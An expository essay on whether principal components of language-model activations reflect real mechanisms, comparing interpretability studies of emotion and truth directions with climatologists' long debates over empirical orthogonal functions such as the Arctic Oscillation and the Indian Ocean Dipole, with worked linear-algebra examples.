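# Do Principal Directions in Activation Space Correspond to Real Mechanisms in the Model?

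## Activations, principal components and what counts as a mechanism

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing high-dimensional data with a few dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, apply PCA to activations, the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The leading direction often matches a recognisable contrast, such as pleasant versus unpleasant or true versus false, and researchers name it accordingly. The name may describe a working part of the model, or only a pattern in the texts it was given. Climatologists, who apply PCA to maps of pressure and temperature, have argued over the same problem since the 1970s.

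*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) shows how natural it is to name a principal direction. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded its activations on every story, averaged them by emotion and subtracted the overall average, which left one vector per emotion. Then they ran PCA on the 171 vectors. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variance, with fear and panic at one end and joy and optimism at the other. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of pleasure. They therefore called the direction valence, the psychologists' word for pleasantness.

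Sofroniew and colleagues called this result a sanity check and expected that a much simpler language-processing model might produce a similar pattern from the same stories. If they are right, some of the pattern comes from the stories themselves.

### From activations to components

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer passes information to later ones through a running list of this kind, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream by a linear projection and adding its result back in. The list may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands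 in a large one, so an activation is a point in a space of that many dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that this space has no privileged axes. If you rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any single number in the list to mean anything by itself. Researchers look for meaningful directions instead, and PCA produces a ranked list of directions without needing labels.

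The algebra is short. Take a collection of activations, subtract their average, and call each resulting vector x. The covariance matrix C holds, in row i and column j, the average product of coordinates i and j. For a direction u of length one, the score of x is u·x, the coordinate of the point along u, and the variance of the scores is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the u that makes this variance largest. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the answer with a Lagrange multiplier, which holds the length of u at one, and arrive at

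Cu = λu.

The vector u is an eigenvector of C, which means that C stretches it without turning it. The stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue and equals the variance of the data along u. The principal components are the eigenvectors ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. They are all at right angles to each other, and the scores on any two are uncorrelated. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the fraction of the variance that its component explains. If u solves the equation, so does −u, so the sign of a component is arbitrary and which end of "valence" counts as positive is a convention.

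In a second definition, which goes back to Karl Pearson at the start of the twentieth century, the first principal component is the line through the mean that minimises the mean squared distance from the points to the line. The two definitions agree because of Pythagoras' theorem. A point's squared distance from the mean equals its squared score plus its squared distance from the line. This total is the same for every line through the mean, so the line that maximises the mean squared score also minimises the mean squared distance from the points to the line.

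Four points are enough to check this by hand: (5, 0), (3, 4), (−5, 0) and (−3, −4). Their mean is zero. The average squared first coordinate is (25 + 9 + 25 + 9)/4 = 17, the average squared second coordinate is (0 + 16 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8, and the average product is (0 + 12 + 0 + 12)/4 = 6. So C has rows (17, 6) and (6, 8), and its eigenvalues solve

(17 − λ)(8 − λ) − 36 = λ² − 25λ + 100 = 0,

which gives 20 and 5. The eigenvector for 20 points along (2, 1) and the eigenvector for 5 along (−1, 2). The first component explains 20/25, or 80%, of the variance. As for the distances, all four points lie at squared distance 25 from the centre, and each has a squared score of 20 on the first component, which leaves 5. The horizontal axis would have left a mean squared distance of 8, and the vertical axis 17.

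Suppose that the points are states of a small machine with two switches. In one version, only one switch acts at a time. The first switch moves the state to (5, 0) or (−5, 0), and the second moves it to (3, 4) or (−3, −4). The first principal component then lies exactly halfway between the two switches' directions and matches neither. In another version, both switches always act, one adding (4, 2) or its negative and the other adding (−1, 2) or its negative. This machine visits the same four points, but the components match its switches' directions exactly. Because both machines produce the same points and the same covariance matrix, we would have to open the machine and move a switch to tell which one we had.

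### The climatologists' version

Meteorologists call the same directions empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs). The term comes from Edward Lorenz, who used the method in a forecasting project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956. *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science* (Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2007) notes that Obukhov had applied it to weather data about a decade earlier. Lorenz wanted an objective way to classify slowly changing weather patterns for monthly outlooks, according to UCAR's *Background in meteorology*. His data formed a table with a row for each time and a column for each place, and a table of activations has the same shape.

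| Climatology | Language model | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Grid point | Coordinate of the activation | Column of the data table |
| Month | Token or prompt | Row of the data table |
| One month's map, minus the average map | One activation, minus the average activation | x |
| EOF, drawn as a map | Direction in activation space | Eigenvector u |
| Strength of the pattern in each month | Score of each token or prompt | u·x |

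In the emotion study, each row was an average over all the stories for one emotion. Climatologists usually reserve "principal component" for the series of scores, while interpretability researchers mostly use it to mean the direction.

The algebra is the same in both fields, but researchers name the directions differently. A climatologist looks at the pattern on a map, where opposite signs over Iceland and the Azores already suggest some physics. An interpretability researcher has no such map, because adjacent coordinates of an activation are not neighbours in any useful sense. They instead name a direction by reading the prompts that score highest and lowest on it, so the name depends on which prompts were included.

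Climatologists are careful about interpreting principal directions, which they call empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), even when they can plot them on a map. Shea, in *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, warns that the method is not based on physical principles and that its patterns only sometimes have a physical interpretation. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) go further in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, arguing that nobody can expect in advance that a single EOF has a meaning of its own, and that anyone who claims it does must support the claim with other arguments.

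### Four claims behind one name

Someone who says "the first component is valence" may be claiming that the direction summarises the data well, that it recurs in new data, that it varies independently of the other components, or that it is a mechanism in the model. Each claim is roughly stronger than the one before, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones, since two real mechanisms may well vary together.

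Of these claims, PCA guarantees only the one about summary, and only in the sense that no other single direction captures more of the variance in these particular data. How good the summary is depends on how much variance the direction explains. In Claude, the valence direction explained 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors, so most of it lay in other directions. PCA also returns second and third directions whether or not they correspond to anything meaningful. The work behind *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, first treated the second direction as an imaginary axis and truth as a rotation towards it. Later tests refuted this. On facts the model knew, the second and higher directions did not help separate true statements from false ones.

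Testing whether a component recurs requires new data and a new fit. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion study on the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text. The first component again matched valence, explaining 26.7% of the variance and correlating at 0.72 with human ratings. The second correlated at 0.67 with arousal, the difference between calm and agitated emotions, about as strongly as in Claude. But when Hollowell refitted the components on only the 45 emotions with human ratings, the second no longer matched arousal, and Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

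Other studies find the same contrast. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used a different collection of texts and found that the first component alone captured valence well, while arousal was spread over several components. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) covers 21 combinations of model and stimulus source. The first component had a median correlation of 0.90 with human valence ratings, but the second component matched arousal much less consistently. However, each of those sets contains only six emotions, and a high correlation is far more likely to arise by chance with six points than with 45.

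The valence direction recurs, but that does not show that it is part of the model's computation. Hollowell used new stories, but Claude wrote them from the same prompt, and a valence correlation of 0.48 was already present in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer acts. Models that learned from similar text and then read similar stories may share a direction because the text itself is structured by valence.

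Components that separate true from false statements have recurred less reliably. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran PCA directly on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models for simple statements of the form "The city of X is in Y." True and false statements separated cleanly, and the first component from the city statements also separated true from false in several other datasets. But when they added the word "not" to the statements, the direction separating true from false in the 13-billion-parameter model became nearly perpendicular to the original one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a similar limit in a later LLaMA model. True and false city statements separated clearly, but the separation collapsed on open-domain claims, where the leading components mainly reflected differences in wording and syntax.

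PCA guarantees that component scores are uncorrelated, but not that they are independent, which is the property people most often assume without checking. Shea's guide itself calls principal components "independent" by construction. Correlation measures only straight-line association, so uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Monahan and colleagues give the standard counterexample: let a follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and let b = a². The covariance of a and b is the average of a³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel, yet a completely determines b. PCA on many such pairs returns two components, one along b with two thirds of the variance and one along a with the remaining third, although only one quantity is varying. Zero correlation does imply independence for jointly Gaussian data, but activations need not be Gaussian.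 Tropical Pacific sea temperatures show a similar dependence. The second EOF has strongly positive scores in both strong El Niño and strong La Niña events, which are opposite extremes of the first. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the joint distribution of the scores, which must show that knowing one score changes nothing about the other, including its spread. A scatter plot is often enough to check this.

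Whether something is a mechanism depends on the model's computation, so describing the data cannot establish it. A mechanism here means a part of the computation that holds a specific variable, so that altering the part changes later computation as a change in that variable would. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits an explanation of this kind into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. A good example is addition, which is used in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. A model that adds 17 and 25 by the school method must carry a one. Suppose a researcher believes that some part of the residual stream holds the carry. The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces that part with its value from a sum that needs no carry. If the belief is right, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. Any other result counts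 against it. Removing the part altogether, which is called ablation, tests whether the model needs it.

Reading a variable off the activations is much weaker evidence of a mechanism, because later layers may not use that variable. Marks and Tegmark compared two ways of finding a truth direction that classified statements with similar accuracy. They then added each direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering, to make the model treat false statements as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions found from statements about cities scored 0.77 and 0.13, where 1 means complete success.

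Neither of those directions was a principal component. The better one ran from the average false statement to the average true one. Similarly, in the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues changed the model's stated preferences by steering with 35 individual emotion vectors, including "blissful" and "hostile", rather than with a principal component. That is good evidence about those vectors, but it doesn't automatically apply to the first component of all 171, just as a push along (2, 1) in the four-point example need not correspond to moving one switch.

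The difference matters in practice for AI safety. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes using named directions to measure how strongly a concept is present in an activation, and to change a model's behaviour by shifting the activation along that direction. Researchers do both with directions for truthfulness, emotion and a model's persona, and both uses depend on the name being right. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false separated in one direction for statements that one number is larger than another, and in the opposite direction for statements that it is smaller. A lie detector built on the "larger" statements would work well on more statements of that kind, but it would mark true "smaller" statements as false.

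## When principal components match a system's own modes

Principal components sometimes coincide with the parts of the system that produced the data, and for linear systems the exact conditions are known. In 1984 the climate scientist Gerald North compared EOFs with the modes of a linear system driven by random disturbances and found that the two agree only in a very special class of cases. Monahan, North and colleagues later restated this result for a finite list of variables, which makes it easy to compare with a network's activations.

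### Linear systems driven by noise

Let x be the state of a system, measured from its average. In the model

dx/dt = Ax + noise,

the matrix A determines how the state would change if nothing disturbed it, and the noise adds a small random push at every moment. Suppose that the state starts along an eigenvector of A. It then stays on that line and shrinks towards zero at a fixed rate, which the eigenvalue gives. The eigenvectors are therefore the system's own modes. The system is stable if every mode dies away, so that only the noise keeps x varying.

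After a while the pushes and the decay balance. With a single variable that decays at rate k, the noise adds variance at some rate β² and the decay removes it at 2k times the current variance, so the variance settles at β²/2k. The same bookkeeping for many variables gives an equation for the covariance matrix C:

AC + CAᵀ = −BBᵀ.

Here BBᵀ is the covariance matrix of the pushes. C depends on both the system and the noise, and PCA uses only C.

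The components match the modes if A is normal and the noise is spatially white. A normal matrix satisfies AAᵀ = AᵀA, so its eigenvectors are at right angles. Spatially white noise is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions, so BBᵀ = β²I. Monahan gives a short proof in the lecture slides *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes*. With axes along the eigenvectors of A, each coordinate decays by itself and receives its own separate noise, so C is diagonal, and a mode with eigenvalue λ has variance β²/(2|λ|). The mode that decays most slowly has the most variance and is the first component. If two modes decay at the same rate, their variances are equal and the components may point anywhere in the plane they span.

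In a system like this, the leading component also has a causal meaning. It is the mode that decays most slowly, so a push of a given size has its strongest effect along it.

### Why the conditions usually fail

Monahan and colleagues consider a non-normal A typical in geophysics. It arises wherever neighbouring layers of air or water move at different speeds or a fast system is coupled to a slow one. Hannachi and colleagues likewise point out that the modes of simple linearised atmospheric models are not at right angles to each other. Principal components cannot match such modes because they are always at right angles.

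Noise is rarely white either, because a disturbance in one place tends to come with disturbances nearby. If every direction decays at the same rate k, for example, then C = BBᵀ/2k, and the components describe only the noise. Correlated noise does no harm if its covariance, BBᵀ, has the same eigenvectors as A, but Monahan and colleagues consider that highly unlikely.

They illustrate the mismatch with a system of two variables. Its matrix A has rows (−0.1, −0.9 cot φ) and (0, −1), where φ is an adjustable angle. One mode lies along the horizontal axis and decays at rate 0.1, and the other lies at angle φ to it and decays at rate 1. At φ = 90° the modes are perpendicular and A is normal. At φ = 70° the rows are (−0.1, −0.328) and (0, −1), and multiplying A by (cos 70°, sin 70°) gives the negative of that vector, as expected for a mode with eigenvalue −1.

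Noise of strength σ acts only on the second variable. Solving the equation for C at 70° gives σ²/22 times a matrix with rows (10.73, −3.28) and (−3.28, 11). Its leading eigenvector explains 65% of the variance and lies at −46°, far from both modes.

An upward push of size 1 is the sum of a push of 1.06 along the 70° mode and one of 0.36 to the left along the horizontal mode. The 70° part fades quickly, while the horizontal part lasts ten times longer, so the state is first above the centre and then to the left of it. After a downward push, the state is first below the centre and then to the right. Over many pushes, the points therefore spread out from upper left to lower right.

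We can solve the equation again with equal noise on both variables to see which of the two failed conditions causes the mismatch here.

| | Directions | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| The system's modes | 0° and 70° | |
| EOFs, noise on the second variable only | −46° and 44° | 65% and 35% |
| EOFs, equal noise on both variables | −2° and 88° | 92% and 8% |

With equal noise, the leading EOF is within 2° of the slow mode, even though A is still not normal. Most of the first EOF's error in this example therefore came from the unequal noise. The second EOF still misses its mode by 18° because it has to be perpendicular to the first.

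The leading EOF of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific looks much like a fully developed El Niño. But according to Monahan and colleagues, the disturbances that grow into an El Niño bear little resemblance to the developed pattern. Someone who warmed the ocean along the leading EOF would imitate the end of the process and learn little about how it starts. Steering a language model along a principal component could likewise imitate the end of a process while teaching us little about how it starts.

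### A moving jet and an orbiting planet

A nonlinear system may have no modes in the sense used so far, but each principal component might still follow one natural quantity, such as the position of a wind belt. Monahan and Fyfe (2005), in *On the Physical Nature of Zonal Jet EOFs*, worked out a case where this can be checked by hand. They modelled the jet, the belt of westerly wind in the middle latitudes, as a bell curve that changes in strength and moves north and south. They fitted the model to Southern Hemisphere winters from 1958 to 2003. The jet's strength averaged 23.3 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.7 metres per second, and its centre lay near 47.5° south, with a standard deviation of 2.7 degrees.

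Let g be the bell shape, y the latitude, U the strength and d the displacement of the jet from its usual place. For small displacements,

U g(y − d) ≈ U g(y) − U d g′(y) + ½ U d² g″(y).

Each term is a fixed pattern multiplied by a number that changes from day to day. The pattern g′ is a dipole, positive on one side of the jet and negative on the other, and its number is Ud. Monahan and Fyfe show that the dipole is the leading EOF under the observed conditions, and that its score is approximately proportional to the jet's strength times its displacement. The score therefore combines two quantities that vary independently in the model and have no obvious link in the observations. For example, a shift of two degrees scores 30% higher when the jet blows at 26 metres per second than when it blows at 20.

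If the strength is fixed and only the position varies, there are still two components. The first is the dipole, with a score proportional to d. The second is a three-part pattern, negative in the middle and positive on both sides, with a score proportional to d² minus its average. The two scores are uncorrelated, but they trace a parabola when plotted against each other. When the strength also varies, it adds a single-hump pattern that is not perpendicular to the three-part one. EOFs must be perpendicular, so PCA returns blends of these two patterns. Monahan and Fyfe add that no other set of fixed patterns, including a rotated one, would separate strength from position in the scores.

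This problem is minor in practice for the dipole. The jet's strength varies by only about 12% of its mean, so the leading score is mostly displacement, and the extra component that displacement produces has only about a twentieth of the variance of the first. A meteorologist who called the leading EOF "jet position" would be nearly right, but only because those two numbers happen to be small, and one needs a model of the jet to know which numbers to check. The same algebra applies to activations wherever one variable in a network scales the effect of another.

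A planet's orbit gives a cleaner example, which Monahan and colleagues take from Mo and Ghil. The orbit is an ellipse. Its long axis is the first EOF and its short axis is the second, and both are real features of the orbit. Neither gives a law of motion by itself, because a planet at a given position along the long axis could be moving out or coming back. The two coordinates together do describe the motion, because the planet never leaves the plane they span. PCA has found the right plane, but it would be a mistake to look for a separate mechanism behind each axis. Monahan and colleagues still count the discovery that orbits are elliptical as a crucial step towards Newton's mechanics, so a good summary can be very valuable before anyone has an explanation.

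### One layer of a network

For a linear layer of a neural network the algebra is shorter, since each input passes through the layer once and there is no balance to wait for. Let the layer multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, so that h = Wx, and let S be the covariance matrix of the inputs. With the averages subtracted, hhᵀ = W xxᵀ Wᵀ. W is the same for every input, so averaging over the data gives

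C = W S Wᵀ.

The input statistics S now play the role that the noise played in the weather equation. The singular value decomposition of W, UΣVᵀ, shows what W itself contributes. W maps perpendicular input directions, the columns of V, to perpendicular output directions, the columns of U, and stretches each by a factor called its singular value. If the inputs are white, S is a multiple of the identity and C is the same multiple of UΣ²Uᵀ. The principal components of the output are then the columns of U, the layer's own output directions, ranked by their singular values.

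The same layer can produce different principal components when only its inputs change. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If the inputs are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, the outputs have variances 4 and 1, and the principal components match the layer's modes. If the second input has variance 9 instead, the output variances are 4 and 9, and the leading component is the direction the layer stretches least. If both inputs have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.75, the output covariance matrix C has rows (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). Its leading component lies 22.5° from the first axis and explains 92% of the variance, although that direction is not one of the layer's modes.

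The residual stream adds a complication because many layers write to it. If h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, the covariance of h contains a term for each layer and cross terms that depend on how the two layers' inputs vary together. A principal component of the residual stream can therefore depend on both the weights of several layers and the statistics of the text.

Researchers have begun to build this dependence into their tools. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the read and write matrices of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Comparing these matrices directly can mislead because some of their directions carry hardly any activation. The method therefore runs PCA on the input activations and scales each direction in a head's matrix by how much the data vary along it. Multiplying the scaled matrix by its transpose gives WSWᵀ, up to a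 constant.

Inputs inside a trained model are far from white. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) measures the overlap between the input directions of weight matrices and the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance. In one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for some of the largest and some of the smallest singular values, which is high for a space of 768 dimensions. In Pythia, a model whose developers published its training checkpoints, there was no overlap before training. After 1,000 updates, the input directions with the largest singular values had begun to align with the eigenvectors in every type of weight matrix.

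If the layer's input directions are eigenvectors of S, the principal components are again the layer's output directions, even when the inputs are not white. This is because VᵀSV is then diagonal in C = UΣ(VᵀSV)ΣUᵀ. Each component's variance is the squared singular value times the variance of the inputs along the matching input direction, so the components may be in a different order than they would be with white inputs.

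*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why training might produce such alignment. Random variation in the training updates expands the activations, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, contracts them. If the two balance at the end of training and the model has reached a minimum of its loss, the covariance of a layer's outputs becomes proportional to WWᵀ, as it would be with white inputs. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, the correlation between the entries of these two matrices rose above 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks, it was higher in later layers and with more weight decay. The theory covers only fully connected layers, and two matrices with a correlation of 0.7 can still have quite different individual eigenvectors.

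Ziyin and colleagues prove that if their alignment relations all hold exactly, the covariance is proportional to a projection, so the variance is the same in every direction the layer uses. PCA would then recover the layer's subspace perfectly, but the individual components within that subspace would be arbitrary.

### When the components are the causes

A layer's singular directions need not be the variables that interest anyone. Suppose instead that an activation is a sum of separate causes,

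h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …,

where each f is a direction of length one and each a is the strength of that cause on a given input. If the directions are perpendicular and the strengths are uncorrelated, then C is the sum of the terms var(aᵢ) fᵢfᵢᵀ, and multiplying it by fᵢ gives var(aᵢ) fᵢ. Every cause is a principal component. If the variances also differ from each other, PCA returns exactly these directions. The machine whose two switches always acted together was of this kind. Otherwise a component will usually merge several causes.

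PCA cannot tell us whether the conditions hold, because it returns perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores from any data whatever. Besides, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) emphasises. If we stretched some coordinates of an activation and adjusted the next linear map to undo the stretch, the model's output would stay the same, but the angles and the components would change. (A rotation, by contrast, preserves angles, so the components simply rotate along with the space.)

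Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that networks can come close to the favourable case. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, they trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden random processes generated in parallel. Each token combined the five outputs into a single number, and nothing in it indicated that there were five processes. To predict the next token well, the model had to track the likely state of each process. This would take 242 dimensions if the model tracked every combination of states, but only ten, two per process, if it tracked the processes separately.

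Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 principal components before training and 11 after. To find the directions that represented each process, the researchers varied one process at a time, kept the other four fixed and ran PCA on the resulting activations. The first two components for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for every other process. In the token embeddings, successive components sorted the tokens by the outputs of the individual processes.

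They then replaced a fifth of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost some information. The models still moved towards about ten dimensions. Training seems to push these models towards perpendicular subspaces, and the atmosphere has no comparable tendency. But each process occupied a plane, so no single component stood for a process, and the researchers could vary one process at a time only because they had built the data. They write that finding such subspaces without knowing the causes will need new tools, and that the result plausibly extends to larger models, which they did not test.

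Principal components may not match the underlying causes if those causes are correlated, even when their directions are perpendicular. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The input had 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. A linear autoencoder with m internal dimensions learned the subspace of the top m principal components. A version that set negative outputs to zero did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

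In that last network every feature has its own direction, but PCA on the activations would not find those directions. Because W in the formula WSWᵀ is a rotation, the activations' principal components are rotated versions of the input's, which are patterns around the whole ring. In the linear network, PCA recovers the subspace that the model uses, but no component is one of the 12 features.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, come closest to matching North's result, though for training rather than for the finished model. They simplify a language model to a set of word and context vectors that training can adjust freely. Training drives these vectors towards the singular value decomposition of a table that records which words can follow which contexts. With a squared-error loss and small starting values, the singular directions emerge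 at different times, starting with those that have the largest singular values. The directions are therefore real modes of the learning process. They were also easy to name on a toy set of sentences about organisms, where the first separated animals from plants and the second separated mammals from other animals.

On real text, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words from children's stories or Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis could no longer interpret the directions one at a time. When they grouped words by their signs on the top five to seven directions together, categories such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names emerged. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, and practical language models have far fewer. Under the theory, though, a direction can be a real mode of a system without corresponding to anything a person would name.

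## How components merge separate causes and split single ones

When the causes behind a dataset are not perpendicular, one principal component can merge parts of several causes, a failure called mixing. PCA can also spread a single cause over several components, which is called splitting. Climatologists have argued about both for more than twenty years, mainly over a pressure pattern around the Arctic and a temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean.

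### Two independent causes in one component

Ambaum, Hoskins and Stephenson (2001), in *Arctic Oscillation or North Atlantic Oscillation?*, give an example with three variables. Let x and z vary independently, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let y = −x − z. Then y has variance 2 and a covariance of −1 with each of the others, so the covariance matrix C has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

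Multiplying C by (1, −2, 1) gives (3, −6, 3), so (1, −2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying C by (1, 0, −1) leaves the vector unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The third eigenvector, (1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue zero because the three variables always sum to zero. The total variance is 4, so the first component explains 75% of it and the second explains 25%.

The first component gives x and z equal weights, although the two are independent. Their weights share a sign only because both variables tend to move in the opposite direction from y. If x and z were measured at two distant places, a map of this component would make those places seem to rise and fall together.

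Each data point is x times the pattern (1, −1, 0) plus z times the pattern (0, −1, 1), where x and z are the two causes. The angle between these patterns is 60°, so they cannot both be components. The first score is proportional to x + z and the second to x − z. Both scores correlate with x at 0.71. The first correlates with z at 0.71 and the second at −0.71, so neither score measures a single cause.

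### The Arctic Oscillation

In 1998 Thompson and Wallace introduced the Arctic Oscillation (AO), the first EOF of sea-level pressure over the Northern Hemisphere. In this pattern, when pressure is low over the Arctic, it is high near the Azores and over the North Pacific. The older North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a pressure seesaw between Iceland and the Azores, with no Pacific part. The scores of the two patterns correlate at 0.92, so forecasters can use either one for many purposes.

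The AO and the NAO suggest different mechanisms, however. Thompson and Wallace proposed in 2000 that the AO may come from an "annular mode", a fluctuation in the whole ring of winds around the pole, which mountains and other surface features make uneven. The NAO suggests a mechanism local to the Atlantic. The AO had good statistical support. It appears in every season and on timescales from weeks to decades, and in the data that Ambaum and colleagues used, it explained 25% of the variance, against 14% for the second EOF. With a gap that large, a small sample is unlikely to have mixed the two components.

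Deser replied in 2000 that the pressures near the Azores and over the Pacific are not significantly correlated, so the AO does not describe a link between the two oceans. Ambaum and colleagues repeated the test with 76 winter months from 1979 to 1997. They reported correlations of −0.64 between the Azores and Iceland, −0.22 between the Pacific and Iceland, and −0.10 between the Azores and the Pacific. With 76 independent months, a correlation must be at least 0.23 in size to be significant at the 95% level, so only the Azores–Iceland correlation was significant. Yet the first EOF of the three series, which explained 59% of the variance, had weights of 0.38 for the Azores, −0.86 for Iceland and 0.33 for the Pacific. These weights are close to the first component of x, y and z, which is (0.41, −0.82, 0.41) when scaled to length one.

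The correlation between the Pacific and Iceland is less certain than the other two. The covariances that Ambaum and colleagues report for the three places imply −0.29 rather than −0.22, which would pass their test, and Deser had found this link significant. The uncertainty matters because the Pacific enters the first EOF mainly through this link. If we set both of the Pacific's covariances to zero and recompute the EOFs, the first is purely Atlantic and the second purely Pacific. The Pacific part of the AO may therefore be evidence of a link between the Pacific and the Arctic, but not between the Pacific and the Azores, whose correlation is −0.10 by either calculation.

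Ambaum and colleagues also reasoned that a physical process should leave matching patterns in every quantity it affects. They ran PCA on the streamfunction about 1.5 kilometres up, a map from which one can calculate the winds. Its first EOF was the Pacific–North American pattern, a known regional pattern, and its second was the NAO. Neither looked like a ring. They then restricted the maps to the Atlantic and Europe. Pressure, streamfunction, wind and temperature now all had the NAO as their first EOF, and the scores from the four maps correlated with each other at 0.86 or more. (Rotating the hemispheric pressure EOFs also produced the two regional patterns.)

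A map restricted to the Atlantic can show only the Atlantic part of a pattern, so a ring-shaped mode would look much like the NAO there too. But the leading pattern differed between hemispheric maps of different quantities, which is harder to explain if one hemispheric mode dominates them all.

The winds also fit the annular view poorly. The Azores centre of the AO lies on a region of normally high pressure, while the Pacific centre lies on the Aleutian Low. A rise in the AO therefore strengthens the Atlantic jets and weakens the Pacific one, rather than strengthening the whole ring uniformly.

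Ambaum and colleagues concluded that the NAO may be the more physically relevant pattern, but they did not rule out an annular mechanism. If one process disturbed the winds around the pole at a random longitude each time, places further south would be uncorrelated even though a single mechanism drove them all. The Southern Hemisphere may work like this.

A single process could also produce the components in the three-variable example. Each month it would affect one ocean at random, producing (1, −1, 0) or (0, −1, 1) with a random sign. Every entry of the covariance matrix would be half what it is with two independent causes, so the components and their percentages would be the same. PCA therefore cannot distinguish between the Atlantic and annular accounts here.

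Cassou, Cherchi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the debate in *Annex IV* of the UN climate panel's sixth assessment report, when it was still unresolved. Some researchers treat the AO and the NAO as indistinguishable, while others consider the AO a statistical artefact of two regional modes. The report often treats the AO and the NAO as one because their scores are so similar. That is reasonable for describing the weather, but it doesn't establish whether a disturbance in the Pacific belongs to the same mechanism as one in the Atlantic.

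### The Indian Ocean Dipole

If we change the sign of y, the same example describes a strip of ocean with two independent sources of warmth. Source x warms the west and the centre, and source z warms the centre and the east, so the temperatures from west to east are x, x + z and z. The first component is now (1, 2, 1), a warming of the whole basin, and it still explains 75% of the variance. The second is (1, 0, −1), a dipole in which the west warms while the east cools. Neither source produces a dipole, and temperatures in the west and the east are uncorrelated.

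Dietmar Dommenget and Mojib Latif made this argument in 2002 using artificial data built from three known modes. The second EOF of the data was a dipole that was not present in any of the three modes. They applied the same argument to the Indian Ocean Dipole, which Saji and colleagues had proposed in 1999 as a mode of the ocean and atmosphere in its own right. In its positive phase, the sea cools off Sumatra and Java and warms in the west, while eastern Africa gets more rain and Indonesia and parts of Australia get less.

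In monthly data for the tropical Indian Ocean, the first EOF is a warming or cooling of the whole basin and the second is the dipole. By itself, this is weak evidence that the ocean has a dipole, because PCA would probably return something like one even if the ocean had none. The second pattern must be perpendicular to the first, which means that the products of their values at each location add up to zero. If every value in the first pattern is positive, the second must therefore have both positive and negative values. According to Hannachi and colleagues, the meteorologist John Horel observed in 1981 that the line between the two signs generally runs through the places where the first pattern is strongest.

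Behera and colleagues defended the dipole in 2003. They read the first EOF as the Indian Ocean's response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and the second as the dipole mode. Dommenget and Latif replied that this reading was wrong and that an EOF tends to combine many modes.

An ocean can have a real dipole even if its west and east don't vary in opposite directions, so checking for opposite variation can miss one. Suppose the ocean has a basin-wide mode b and a dipole d, which are independent and have variance ½ each. Let the temperatures from west to east be b + d, 2b and b − d. The covariance between west and east is the variance of b minus the variance of d, which is zero. The whole covariance matrix is identical to that of the ocean with two overlapping sources. If all the causes are Gaussian, no statistic of these simultaneous temperatures can distinguish the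 two oceans, although PCA identifies the causes correctly only in the ocean with the dipole.

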